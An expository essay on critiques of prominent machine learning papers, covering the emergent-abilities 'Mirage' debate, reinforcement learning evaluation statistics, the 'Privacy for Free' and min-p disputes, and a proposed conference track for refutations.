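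### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

The 2023 award went to a critique of a claim about language models that had attracted far more attention. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. It concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. Graphs of test scores against model size seemed to support this, because scores stayed near zero or chance over a wide range of sizes and then rose sharply. Some safety researchers worried that a larger model might acquire a dangerous ability without warning.

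Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered another explanation for the jumps. Language models write in tokens, which are short chunks of text, and many tests give credit only if every token of an answer is right. Let p be the chance that a model gets any one token right. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, the chance that it gets all L tokens right is

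exact-match accuracy = p^L

Take answers of ten tokens, and suppose that p rises steadily as models grow.

| Chance that each token is right | Wrong tokens expected in ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.006 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.028 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.107 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.349 |

The first two columns change by the same amount at every step. The third barely changes at first, then rises by 24 points in the last step. To a researcher who plots only the third column, an ability seems to appear suddenly, although the model has been improving at a constant rate.

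Small tests make the illusion stronger. If answers are ten tokens long and a model has a 0.5 chance of getting each token right, it has about a 91 percent chance of getting every answer wrong on a 100-question test. The researcher sees a score of zero and concludes that the ability is absent. With 10,000 questions, the same model would get about ten right.

Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in scores even when the answer is a single letter. Suppose a question has two options, and the probability that a model gives to the right one rises from 0.49 to 0.51. The usual grade goes from 0 to 1, because the right option is now the more probable one. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the right option's probability, improves only from 0.260 to 0.240.

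Schaeffer and colleagues tested predictions they derived from this explanation by having GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Exact-match accuracy jumped for answers of four or five digits, but improvement was smooth when the team scored the same answers by the number of corrections needed. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance on exact match.

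They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed by hand for the benchmark appeared under just two metrics, exact match and the multiple-choice grade. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because if the benchmark used those two metrics for most of its tasks, most findings of any kind would appear under them. A second test avoided this problem by changing only the metric and keeping the task and the model's outputs fixed. On tasks where Google's LaMDA models had shown a jump under the multiple-choice grade, the jump disappeared under the Brier score.

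Finally, they deliberately produced sudden jumps in ability in image networks, where nobody had reported any. As networks that compress and rebuild images grew larger, their average error fell smoothly. But when the team counted only the images rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff, this ability seemed to emerge suddenly.

The BIG-Bench team had already noticed that a sharp rise in accuracy can accompany a smooth change in a more gradual measure, and had discussed whether the metric was partly responsible. Schaeffer and colleagues say that they turned that discussion into precise predictions and tested them. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards* (Globerson, Saenko and colleagues, 2023) lists the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues as one of two outstanding main-track papers in a year when the conference accepted 3,540 of 13,300 submissions. The announcement reprints the abstract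 but doesn't explain the choice.

### What the "Mirage" paper left standing

Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly denied claiming that emergent abilities do not exist, though readers often took "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" to have shown this. They wrote that some claimed abilities appeared to be mirages, and that they had been unable to test several private models said to have emergent abilities. Their arithmetic results come from models of only four sizes, with a 26-fold gap between the largest two. That is too few to establish a sudden jump, and it is also limited evidence that the curve is smooth.

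Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Schaeffer and colleagues disputed the claim that emergent abilities appear sharply and unpredictably. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei defines them as abilities that small models lack and large models have, which does not require a sudden change. He still considers them notable because they are hard to predict from smaller models and nobody explicitly trains a model to have them.

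The choice of metric also depends on what people need. Someone who asks for a sum needs every digit to be right. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.9 gets a ten-digit answer fully right about a third of the time, and a model at 0.6 almost never does. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric may depend on human preferences. On this reading, the change in usefulness is real, and their result means that researchers can anticipate it by tracking a smoother metric.

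Other researchers have found sharp changes that a better metric does not remove. Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that performance on some tasks stays at chance until a model's general prediction error falls below a threshold, even under continuous metrics. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes another kind of evidence, training runs that split into two groups although they differ only in their random seed.

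A smooth average can hide a split between models that learn a skill and models that don't. Suppose that 10 of 100 small models, 50 of 100 medium ones and 90 of 100 large ones learn a skill, and the rest learn nothing. The average score rises steadily with size, but no model learns only part of the skill. Most researchers can afford to train only one large model, so they would see the skill appear suddenly at some size and could not predict which size.

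*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepted the metric critique and looked for jumps in continuous quantities, including the length of the words a model produced and the makeup of its vocabulary. Several of these changed abruptly at the same time, which the paper presents as evidence of a real reorganization. However, an abrupt change in a small model does not show that much larger models gain abilities in the same way.

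The critique has nonetheless changed how researchers check claims of emergent abilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends checking the metric first, then testing whether the jump persists across different groups of questions and different prompts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still calls emergent abilities one of the most interesting effects of scale, but then explains that Schaeffer and colleagues dispute that they appear suddenly.

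### Two critiques of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards, for instance by playing video games. Training is expensive, so researchers often compared programs using a few runs each, even though results can differ greatly between runs. Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues criticized this habit in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021).

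Suppose a new method is only as good as an old one, and both have an average score of 100 with a standard deviation of 20 between runs. If a researcher runs each method three times and compares the averages, the new one will appear at least 10 points better about 27 percent of the time. With 100 runs each, that would happen about twice in 10,000 comparisons. When many teams each try several ideas with a few runs, some will report improvements that are only luck.

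Agarwal's team recommended reporting a range of uncertainty instead of a single figure. They also proposed the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest. If eight runs score 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 800, the one high score raises the ordinary mean to 135, while the interquartile mean is 45.

*Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team evaluated more than 16 prominent publications, some of them six years old, and found that many of the algorithms were not the improvements their designers had claimed. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues call the work extremely valuable but regret that it appeared only after the field had wasted much time and money. They have an interest in the example, since it supports the track they propose, and three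 of them wrote the "Mirage" paper.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, the runner-up of 2025, examined a newer use of reinforcement learning. AI developers train language models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and reward correct answers. Yue and colleagues tested whether this training enables a model to solve problems it could not solve before. They gave the base model (the model before this training) and the trained model many attempts at each problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew.

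An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen. A base model solves one problem in 30 percent of attempts and the other in 5 percent. Training raises the 30 percent to 90 and lowers the 5 percent to 0.1. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 45 percent of problems on average and the base model 17.5 percent. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model solves almost all of them, while the trained model solves about 55 percent. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made models more reliable on problems they could already solve but did not extend the range of problems they could solve.

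The replies again concerned the metric. Wen and colleagues objected in 2025 that a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, so a base model given many attempts gets credit for guesses. On a contest where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has about a 63 percent chance of finding the answer within 1,000 attempts. When they also required the reasoning to be correct, the trained models scored higher than the base models.

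In the same year, a team at Nvidia reported in *ProRL* that longer training on more varied tasks let a model solve problems that its base model failed in many attempts. This weakens the general conclusion of Yue and colleagues, which depended on the amount and variety of training at the time, but it does not contradict their measurements, because they tested models that had received less of this training. NeurIPS (2025) gave seven awards that year, three of them to runners-up. Neither reply shows that the committee was wrong to honor a result that prompted useful experiments.

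### Critiques among the 2026 winners

ICLR and ICML both gave awards in 2026 to papers that reported failures. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, by Laban and colleagues, was one of ICLR's two outstanding papers. It found that language models become much less capable and reliable when users reveal what they want over several messages instead of all at once. In *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) praised its experimental design and new findings. The committee had discussed the objection that the tested models were old, but judged that the conclusions still mattered for newer ones.

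One of the two outstanding papers at ICML 2026 was *The Flexibility Trap*, by Ni and colleagues. It challenged the main selling point of diffusion language models, their ability to fill in the words of an answer in any order, where ordinary language models write from left to right. Ni and colleagues found that on reasoning tasks this freedom lets the models avoid the uncertain words that the rest of the answer depends on, which makes their attempts too similar. They addressed this by making the models write from left to right during reinforcement learning, while still letting them produce several words at once when in use. Alekh Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*, called the view "refreshingly counter-intuitive" and the failure far from obvious beforehand. Gao Huang, a co-author, had also worked on the 2025 runner-up.

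ICML also gave an award to a paper arguing that researchers who align AI with human values are unintentionally building tools for censors. The paper won in the position paper track, where critical arguments are expected, so the award doesn't show how the main track treats critiques. NeurIPS has not yet announced its 2026 awards.

### What the winners have in common, and what a list of winners hides

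The honored critiques were mostly about habits or beliefs that many teams shared. Their main ideas are also easy to remember and reuse. For example, a reader of the "Mirage" paper can apply the fact that 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.35 to the next surprising graph. The papers of 2019 and 2021 also gave researchers better ways to run their own comparisons, and *The Flexibility Trap* came with a training recipe. The 2025 runner-up fits this pattern less well because its main contribution was a finding, although others could easily reuse its test with many attempts.

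These features plausibly helped, but rejected critiques may have had them too, and an award list names only the winners.

The list cannot show whether committees favor critiques either, because it omits how many critiques were submitted. Imagine a conference with 20,000 submissions and five awards, one of them for a critique. If 1,000 of the submissions were critiques, one in 1,000 critiques won an award, compared with one in 4,750 other papers, so critiques did much better. If 5,000 were critiques, the rates were one in 5,000 and one in 3,750, so critiques did slightly worse. Until 2026, NeurIPS had no "Negative Results" label that would have helped with the count.

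Award committees see only a small selection of papers. At ICLR 2026, the committee started from 36 papers that had either very high review scores or a recommendation from the area chair. Each of the 12 members read three, and seven advanced none. ICML's program chairs cut 53 candidates to 22 before the committee met, partly by asking whether a paper would interest people outside a small community. A sound critique of a method that few people use would probably fail that test.

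ICLR's committee relied heavily on outside experts whose work was as close as possible to each paper's subject. For a critique, these may be the people whose work it criticizes. They know best whether it is correct, but may also have the most to lose. Kamath and colleagues admit that their process can overlook excellent work, and that experts find some of the best research controversial.

Some critiques cannot win awards because they are never submitted as papers. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues describe a researcher who found that a new training algorithm had beaten a standard one only when the standard one was badly tuned. The researcher said publicly that the community would not value a paper on it, and left the finding on Twitter.

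## Critiques of papers that the conferences had honored, and the proposed refutations track

An award or a full talk marks a paper as one of the year's best, so other researchers are more likely to trust it and build on it. Critics who refute such a paper also challenge the reviewers and committee members who honored it. Critics have disputed an ICML 2022 outstanding paper on privacy and an ICLR 2025 oral on how language models choose their words. In both cases, their main objection was that the experiments compared the new method unfairly with simpler ones.

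### The wrong baseline in "Privacy for Free"

In a membership inference attack, someone tries to work out whether a particular record, such as one patient's scan, was in a model's training data. Dong, Zhao and Lyu (2022), in *Privacy for Free*, proposed to prevent this with dataset condensation, which replaces a large training set with a small set of artificial examples. Other researchers had developed condensation to make training more efficient, and Dong and colleagues argued that it also protects privacy. They offered a proof that any one of n original examples has only a small influence, on the order of m/n, on a model trained on m condensed examples, and they tested the method with membership inference attacks.

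Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022), in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, disputed both the tests and the proof. The tests included a very simple alternative to condensation, which was to train on a randomly chosen 1 percent of the images and ignore the rest. Dong and colleagues reported that attackers did far better against this baseline than against distribution matching, the condensation method they mainly studied. They measured success as

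attack advantage = 2 × (success rate − 50%)

so a coin flip scores 0 percent and a perfect attack scores 100. The reported advantage was 92.8 percent against the baseline and 1.06 percent against distribution matching.

The two figures came from different tests. With distribution matching, the attacker had to guess whether each image in CIFAR-10's training set belonged to the private dataset, which contained half of them. With the baseline, the attacker only had to tell the few images used for training from an equal number of unused ones.

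Suppose the collection has 50,000 images, the private dataset contains 25,000 of them, the baseline trains on 500 of the private images, and an attacker can recognize all 500. In the small test, with 500 used and 500 unused images, the attacker is always right and has an advantage of 100 percent. In the full test, the other 24,500 private images had no effect on the model, so the attacker can't tell them from the 25,000 outsiders. The best strategy is to label all 49,500 of these images as outsiders. That gives 25,500 correct answers out of 50,000, or 51 percent, and an advantage of only 2 percent.

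When Carlini and colleagues ran the full test on the baseline, its advantage fell from 92.8 percent to 1.6 percent. The figure for distribution matching was uncertain by 1.2 points either way, so the experiment did not show that condensation protects privacy better than throwing away 99 percent of the data.

Dong and colleagues disclosed the difference, writing that they "vary a little bit the attack setting" for the baseline. They also ran the smaller test on a version of distribution matching that starts from real images, and found it about as vulnerable as the baseline. Reviewers therefore had a like-for-like comparison that did not favor the new method.

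### What the privacy cost, and what the proof assumed

Carlini and colleagues also objected to the words "for free" because the model trained on condensed images classified 59 percent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while the best ordinary models exceed 96 percent. They compared the method with DP-SGD, the standard way to train a model privately, which limits each example's influence and adds random noise during training. DP-SGD can provide differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance for failure. Smaller values of ε mean stronger protection.

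| Method | Accuracy | Privacy guarantee | Attack advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching | 59% | None | 1.06% ± 1.2 |
| DP-SGD, same network | 61% | ε = 8 | 2.8% ± 0.8 |
| DP-SGD, same network, very weak privacy setting | 77% | None of use (ε above 5,000) | 3.0% ± 1.0 |
| DP-SGD, two earlier papers | 64% and 66% | ε = 2 | Below 0.8% |

The last row is the strongest evidence, because those models were more accurate and came with a guarantee, and attackers did no better against them. The two middle rows are weaker evidence, because their attack figures are both higher than that of distribution matching, though Carlini and colleagues treat them as equal within the margin of error. A guarantee with ε = 8 is also loose, since it allows a probability to change by a factor of nearly 3,000.

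Dong and colleagues had reported an "empirical" ε of 2.30, calculated from a single run of an attack. They compared how often the attack correctly flagged members with how often it wrongly flagged outsiders. A ratio of ten to one gives ln 10, or about 2.30. Carlini and colleagues replied that such a ratio can give a lower bound on ε but not an upper bound, and that even the lower bound requires enough runs to rule out luck.

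An average can also hide a person whose data is badly exposed. To show this, Carlini and colleagues removed all but one image of a class from one copy of CIFAR-10 and all but two from another. They trained many models on condensed versions of each copy, and an attacker could tell every time which copy had been used. Because there were only one or two images of the class to condense, the artificial images showed whether there was a second one.

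Their objections to the proof concern what it assumed. Dong and colleagues had analyzed a simplified version of distribution matching, which starts from a small set of images s′ and moves each one:

new image = s′ − (average of the starting images) + (average of the full dataset)

If three one-pixel starting images have the values 2, 4 and 9, their average is 5. If the full dataset averages 6, the method only adds 1 to each image, so the condensed images are 3, 5 and 10. When the starting images are a random sample of the private data, the two averages are almost the same and the images hardly change, so a model gains nothing from training on them instead of the originals.

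The proof also assumed that training produces a model with parameters θ with a probability proportional to

exp(−sum of the losses of θ on the training examples)

Replacing one example changes the sum by at most the range of the loss, B. This can change the expression by a factor of up to e^B, and the total it is divided by to give a probability by up to another e^B. The probability of any model therefore changes by at most a factor of e^(2B), which is differential privacy with ε = 2B. Making this assumption thus already assumes that training is private, with or without condensation. Dong and colleagues took the assumption from earlier work on designing attacks, where it was harmless.

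Carlini and colleagues posted a short reply in September 2022, about two months after the conference. Critics were still citing it as a preprint in 2025, while the paper it refutes is in ICML's proceedings.

### Min-p, an ICLR oral

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a program called a sampler picks one. Raising a setting called temperature makes the probabilities more equal and the text more varied, but very high temperatures produce nonsense. Most samplers therefore discard unlikely tokens before picking. Top-p, a common method, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a set total, such as 0.9.

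In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) proposed an alternative called min-p. It multiplies the probability of the most likely token by a fixed fraction, such as 0.1, and discards every token whose probability is below the result. It then samples from the remaining tokens.

One of their examples is a sentence about rainbows that should end with "light". At temperature 3, the probabilities of "light", "sunlight" and "water" are 34.4, 8.1 and 3.4 percent. With a fraction of 0.1, the cutoff is a tenth of the highest probability, or 3.44 percent, so only "light" and "sunlight" remain. Top-p would keep many worse options. When the model is less sure, the highest probability is lower, so the cutoff falls and more tokens remain.

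Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improves both the quality and the diversity of text, especially at high temperatures. Their evidence was standard benchmarks, human ratings, ratings by another language model and figures on how many people used it. The paper was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, which earned it an oral presentation.

The test results already showed a limit to the claim. These are the accuracy figures for Mistral 7B, a small language model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems:

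| Temperature | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 36.09% | 35.18% |
| 1.0 | 27.67% | 30.86% |
| 1.5 | 0.68% | 18.42% |
| 2.0 | 0.00% | 6.21% |
| 3.0 | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Min-p does much better at temperatures 1.5 and 2.0, but both samplers do best at the lowest temperature, where they are about equal. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same model scored 24.55 percent with min-p at temperature 3 and 0.46 percent with top-p. GPQA has four options per question, so the min-p score is about what guessing would get. Min-p clearly limits the damage from high temperatures, but this doesn't establish whether it gives better results than a well-chosen lower temperature.

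### The re-analysis of min-p

A Stanford doctoral student spent three months trying to improve on the min-p sampler and came to feel he could make any sampler look best by choosing which results to show. Rylan Schaeffer, who had led the critique of emergent abilities, offered to help him build better comparisons. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) then examined all four kinds of evidence for min-p.

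Schaeffer and colleagues began with the human ratings. Participants had read sets of three stories and rated each set from 1 to 10 for quality and diversity. The paper that ICLR reviewed compared min-p only with top-p. Schaeffer and colleagues found in the published data that participants had also rated basic sampling, which discards no tokens. The paper had not mentioned these scores, which made up a third of the total.

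Nguyen and colleagues had written that min-p "consistently scored higher" than top-p in all settings, based on one statistical test of all the scores combined. Half of those scores came from a "low diversity" condition in which top-p was set to 0.1. At that setting, top-p usually keeps only the most likely token, so the three stories come out nearly the same. Participants rated the stories' diversity at about 2 out of 10, which lowered top-p's overall average. The first author later said publicly that the low-diversity settings were experimental.

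Schaeffer and colleagues therefore tested the high-diversity condition alone. They compared min-p with each of the two other samplers on quality and diversity at three temperatures, 12 comparisons in all. Min-p was significantly better in five at the usual 5 percent level. But 12 independent tests that each have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm have a 46 percent chance of at least one. After they corrected for this, min-p was significantly better in only one comparison, against basic sampling on quality at temperature 3.

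Min-p may still have an advantage, since its average was higher in all 12 comparisons and the correction is a strict one. But the differences were small, and the study was too limited to measure them well because participants saw only one set of three stories for each combination of settings. Basic sampling has no diversity setting, yet its scores for the "low" and "high" diversity conditions at the same temperature differ by as much as 0.6 points, which is more than most of min-p's leads.

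Schaeffer and colleagues then turned to the math problems. A researcher who tries more settings is more likely to find a good score by luck. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten settings will on average be about 1.5 points above the typical score. To account for this, they compared each sampler's best score after the same number of tries. They ran nine models, each before and after the final stage of training, with four samplers, 31 temperatures and up to six further settings per sampler, which took about 6,000 hours on Nvidia A100 processors.

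Schaeffer (2025) reports in a blog post that the choice of sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that top-p did better for the other three. Nguyen and colleagues objected that the critics had used a prompt format meant only for Llama models. The critics, who had copied that format from Nguyen's public notebook, repeated the runs with the standard format and got nearly the same result, except that min-p now did better with two Gemma models.

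The two teams were partly answering different questions. Nguyen and colleagues compared samplers at fixed temperatures because, they wrote, people use them that way. Schaeffer and colleagues compared each sampler's best result across temperatures, which is more useful to someone who wants correct answers to math problems. A novelist who wants temperature 2 for its variety might care more about the first comparison, but math accuracy is a poor measure of success for that purpose. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that min-p may sometimes help at high temperatures, where all the samplers do worse. They tested only the math problems, not GPQA.

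The ratings by another language model had similar problems. Nguyen and colleagues tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and about ten times as many as for basic sampling. They reported the higher of two scores for min-p, 52.01 percent instead of 50.14, but the lower of two for top-p, 50.07 percent instead of 50.43.

The adoption figures were the least defensible part of the paper. Nguyen and colleagues had claimed that over 54,000 projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, used min-p, and that these projects had 1.1 million stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. Schaeffer and colleagues found that eight leading language-model projects had 453,000 stars in total. Nguyen and colleagues explained that they had searched GitHub for "min-p", which also finds unrelated text.

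According to the critics, three of the four reviewers and the area chair had praised the adoption figures. The area chair wrote that min-p had "an extremely high impact". Reviewers rarely have time to repeat an experiment, but a short search would have been enough to question this claim. The figures may have impressed them because they seemed to answer the review form's question about significance.

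### How the authors responded, and where the dispute stands

Nguyen and colleagues accepted many of the criticisms. They withdrew the two GitHub figures, added the missing scores for basic sampling, and replaced top-p's 50.07 percent with 50.43. In a later version, they named the model that wrote the stories for the automated ratings and the model that judged them, which they had not done in the reviewed version. They also removed the claim that min-p won in all settings and thanked Schaeffer and Kazdan for constructive discussions.

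They also ran a second human study, with full stories instead of short paragraphs, more reading time and fairer settings for top-p. They thought it reinforced their findings. From the same data, Schaeffer and colleagues found that min-p led mainly at settings where every sampler scored worse, and that one of min-p's averages was reported as 7.80 when the data gave 5.80.

The later version keeps its main claim, that min-p is better in both quality and diversity, and cites tests by other people with broadly similar results. In one, the developers of a rival sampler found the same gains on GPQA and GSM8K at medium to high temperatures. These tests support the claim about high temperatures, which the critics dispute less.

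The parties also disagreed about how Nguyen and colleagues corrected the paper. After ICLR accepted it, they changed the final version and acknowledged some of the changes in a public comment on OpenReview. Schaeffer welcomed their willingness to update the paper, but called the comment incomplete and complained that no reviewer had checked the new contents. However, it would have been worse for Nguyen and colleagues to publish figures they knew to be unsupported, and ICLR offered no obvious way to send a corrected paper back to its reviewers.

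Later researchers treat the re-analysis as serious evidence but still use min-p. Khanbayov and Kurban wrote in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (October 2026) that min-p's reported advantage disappears when each sampler gets the same amount of tuning, and they described the choice of sampler as "expensive and contested". In *Min-k Sampling*, Ding, Li and colleagues describe min-p as a mainstream method, like top-k and top-p, but one that is very sensitive to temperature.

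Khanbayov and Kurban also help explain why the dispute was so hard to settle. Nearly all samplers keep the most probable tokens and differ only in where they set the cutoff. Two samplers given the same random draws can therefore write identical text until a draw lands on a token that only one of them allows. Sharing draws makes comparisons more precise because it removes differences caused by chance alone.

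Even with this method, Khanbayov and Kurban estimate that detecting a one-point difference in accuracy takes between 8 and 32 answers per question on three common tests, and about 210 on AIME 2025, a short math contest. When researchers generate only one answer per question, the differences they measure will often be noise. Khanbayov and Kurban tested only temperature 1, so their experiments don't show whether min-p helps at the high temperatures for which Nguyen and colleagues recommend it.

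### Errors that stay in the record

Critics have challenged other honored papers. Francesco Orabona argues that the main contribution of *Learning-Rate-Free Learning by D-Adaptation*, an ICML 2023 outstanding paper by Defazio and Mishchenko, had been known for eight years and that stronger results already existed. Schaeffer says that an ICLR 2025 submission on training models with AI-generated data left out evidence against its conclusion, and that ICLR overruled the area chair's rejection and made the paper a spotlight. Schaeffer has published on the opposing side of the scientific question.

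These accounts appear in the position paper by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, who argue that conferences need a formal way to handle such disputes. A journal has a permanent editorial board that can publish a correction or retract an article, while a conference committee's work ends each year. The large machine learning conferences, they write, generally have no procedure for attaching a correction to a published paper and cannot force authors to withdraw one. ICLR allows public comments on OpenReview, but few people see them and no independent expert checks them.

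Errors can therefore spread through later work. One of their examples concerns a common way to get better answers from a language model, which is to generate n answers and keep the one that a scoring program rates highest. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI gave a formula for how far this moves the model from its normal behavior, as measured by a quantity called KL divergence:

KL divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n

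The formula turned out to give only an upper limit on the divergence. Suppose a model has two possible answers, each with a probability of one half. If it generates 100 answers and keeps the best, it will almost certainly give the better one. The true divergence is then about ln 2, or 0.69, while the formula gives 3.62. Several later studies relied on the formula, and the track's proposers know of no effort to check whether correcting it would change their results.

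Better reviewing would prevent some errors, but Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues doubt that conferences can improve it enough. Reviewers are unpaid, have a few weeks, and often know little about the subject, while finding a deep flaw can take months. The min-p case only partly supports this argument. The critics needed far more computing time than any reviewer would use, but doubting the GitHub figures required none.

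### The case for a separate track

The proposers want conferences to create a "Refutations and Critiques" track with its own reviewers and standards. They prefer this name to "Reproducibility" because a result can be reproducible and still support a misleading conclusion. Their example is model collapse, the prediction that AI models will deteriorate as they train on text written by earlier models. The experiments behind the prediction were sound, but each new model in them trained only on its predecessor's output. When later researchers kept the original human data in the training data, models deteriorated little or not at all.

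Part of their case is that reviewers who do not care about a paper are unlikely to find its refutation important. Andreas Kirsch, who co-authored the min-p paper and has also written critiques, submitted a reproduction study to TMLR because the journal invites such studies. According to the proposers, he still had to push back hard against indifferent reviewers. Less often, a reviewer belongs to the criticized team and has a reason to oppose the new paper.

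A separate track could also follow rules that suit critiques. Its reviewers could check whether the criticized authors had a chance to reply, and could drop anonymity where the evidence includes public exchanges that identify the critic. The conference could also link each critique to the paper it concerns, so that readers who find the paper also find the critique. Such links would have helped in both cases here, and they do not require a new track.

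Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues set out four principles for judging submissions:

- A critique must be correct and rigorous, with evidence that reviewers can check for themselves.
- It must be substantive, which means it addresses a paper's central claims, methods or assumptions and not small details or missing citations.
- It must be constructive in tone and purpose, and concern the research and not the people who did it.
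- Its significance depends on how influential the criticized work is and how much the critique changes what the field believes.

The proposal for a refutations track uses the min-p critique as a sample submission. The critique easily meets the track's first two principles, since the team released its code and tested the paper's main claims. It is less clear whether it meets the third. Schaeffer and colleagues call the adoption figures "preposterous" and discuss what the reviewers and the area chair did wrong. Schaeffer's blog post also accuses three reviewers of a lack of effort. A critic may need to describe failures of review to explain how an error got through, but a track with this principle would have to decide how much of that to allow.

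### Objections, replies and what NeurIPS has done

The proposers respond to three objections. The first is that main tracks already accept important critiques. They answer that such papers have a harder time in review, and that critiques published elsewhere get less attention. For example, they report that a critique in the online journal *Distill* has 2 percent as many citations as the paper it criticized. That comparison is weak, because a critique of a famous paper would probably get fewer citations than the original wherever it appeared. The proposers acknowledge that peer-reviewed evidence is scarce and that they rely partly on anecdotes and personal experience.

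Their own careers give evidence for both sides. They wrote several of the critiques they cite, including those of min-p, D-Adaptation, model collapse and emergent abilities, so they know the difficulties at first hand but also stand to benefit from the track. Some of their critiques did very well in the main track, and the one on emergent abilities won an award. NeurIPS 2022 accepted a paper in which Schaeffer and two colleagues refuted a claim that brain-like patterns emerge naturally when a network learns to keep track of its position. They showed that the patterns came from choices the original researchers had made.

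Critics can suffer for their work even if a conference accepts it, however. In the blog post, Schaeffer says that while he was failing to reproduce that work, people accused him of incompetence and laziness, and his adviser made him leave the lab. After the refutation appeared, more than a dozen people told him privately that they had failed to reproduce it too. He was reluctant to name the people who helped with the min-p critique when thanking them, because he thinks that questioning published work has serious downsides and almost no personal benefit. A new track could give critics more recognition, but it could not stop an adviser from making them leave a lab.

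The second objection is that the track would attract petty or hostile papers, or organized campaigns against well-known authors. The proposers consider this a serious risk. They rely on the four principles to limit it, and would give criticized authors a formal chance to respond, as some journals do.

The third is that refutations can be wrong. The proposers cite the first attack on *Ensemble everything everywhere*, which contained errors that the attackers had to correct. They suggest strict standards, several rounds of discussion and a special role for the original authors. This role is consistent with their complaint about reviewers who have a stake in the criticized work, because everyone would know the original authors' interest, while an anonymous reviewer can oppose a critique without revealing one.

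A separate track could also lead main-track reviewers to treat it as the proper place for all critiques and reject papers they would once have accepted. The best critiques could then lose the chance of a main-track award, which would weaken the incentive that the proposers want to strengthen.

NeurIPS published the proposal by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues in its 2025 position paper track. Position papers are arguments for a view, so accepting one does not commit the conference to adopting it. NeurIPS's *Strengthening the AI Research Ecosystem* describes a conference panel on the proposal and two other position papers, one about the flood of AI-generated survey papers and the other about the conference's role in AI policy. The "Negative Results" label that NeurIPS introduced in 2026 keeps papers about failures in the main track. The proposers had argued that this arrangement was not enough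 for critiques.

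## What published papers and experiments on reviewers show about the preference for gains

The proposal for a refutations track relies partly on anecdotes, as its proposers admit. The preference for gains is difficult to measure because researchers may never write up a negative result, they may write it up but not submit it, or reviewers may reject it.

Published papers alone can't show whether reviewers prefer positive results, because researchers may submit fewer of their failures. Suppose 500 projects in a field succeed and 500 fail. If researchers submit 400 of the successes but only 40 of the failures, and reviewers accept 25 percent of each, readers see 100 successes and 10 failures. If researchers instead submit 400 of each, and reviewers accept 25 percent of the successes but only 2.5 percent of the failures, readers see the same numbers. The published record is 91 percent positive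 either way, but the reviewers are biased only in the second case. To tell the cases apart, researchers need data on rejected papers or an experiment on reviewers.

### Machine learning for fluid equations

The best count of published gains in a single subfield comes from physics. Scientists describe the flow of air or water with partial differential equations, which relate the rates at which quantities such as speed and pressure change across space and time. For decades, specialists have refined numerical methods that approximate the solutions, and many researchers now train neural networks to do this faster.

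McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, tried to find every article that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with that of a standard method. They went through the publications of 258 researchers, followed citations to two key articles and examined 358 candidates, of which 82 met their criteria. In 76 of those (93 percent), the researchers claimed to beat the standard method. Four articles reported that machine learning did worse, and two reported similar or mixed results.

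They then asked whether the 76 winning comparisons were fair, using two rules. The first is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. For example, a standard program might take 100 seconds to reach 0.1 percent error, while a neural network takes one second to reach 2 percent error. The network looks 100 times faster, but if the standard program can reach 2 percent error in half a second on a coarser grid, it is twice as fast as the network. The second rule is to compare against an efficient standard method, because a poor choice can be orders of magnitude slower than the best one.

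Sixty of the 76 articles, or 79 percent, broke at least one rule and so had a weak baseline. Fourteen passed and two were doubtful. The verdicts depend on the judgment of two physicists, but the physicists passed articles when unsure and explained each verdict in a supplement. The articles that passed tended to report smaller gains.

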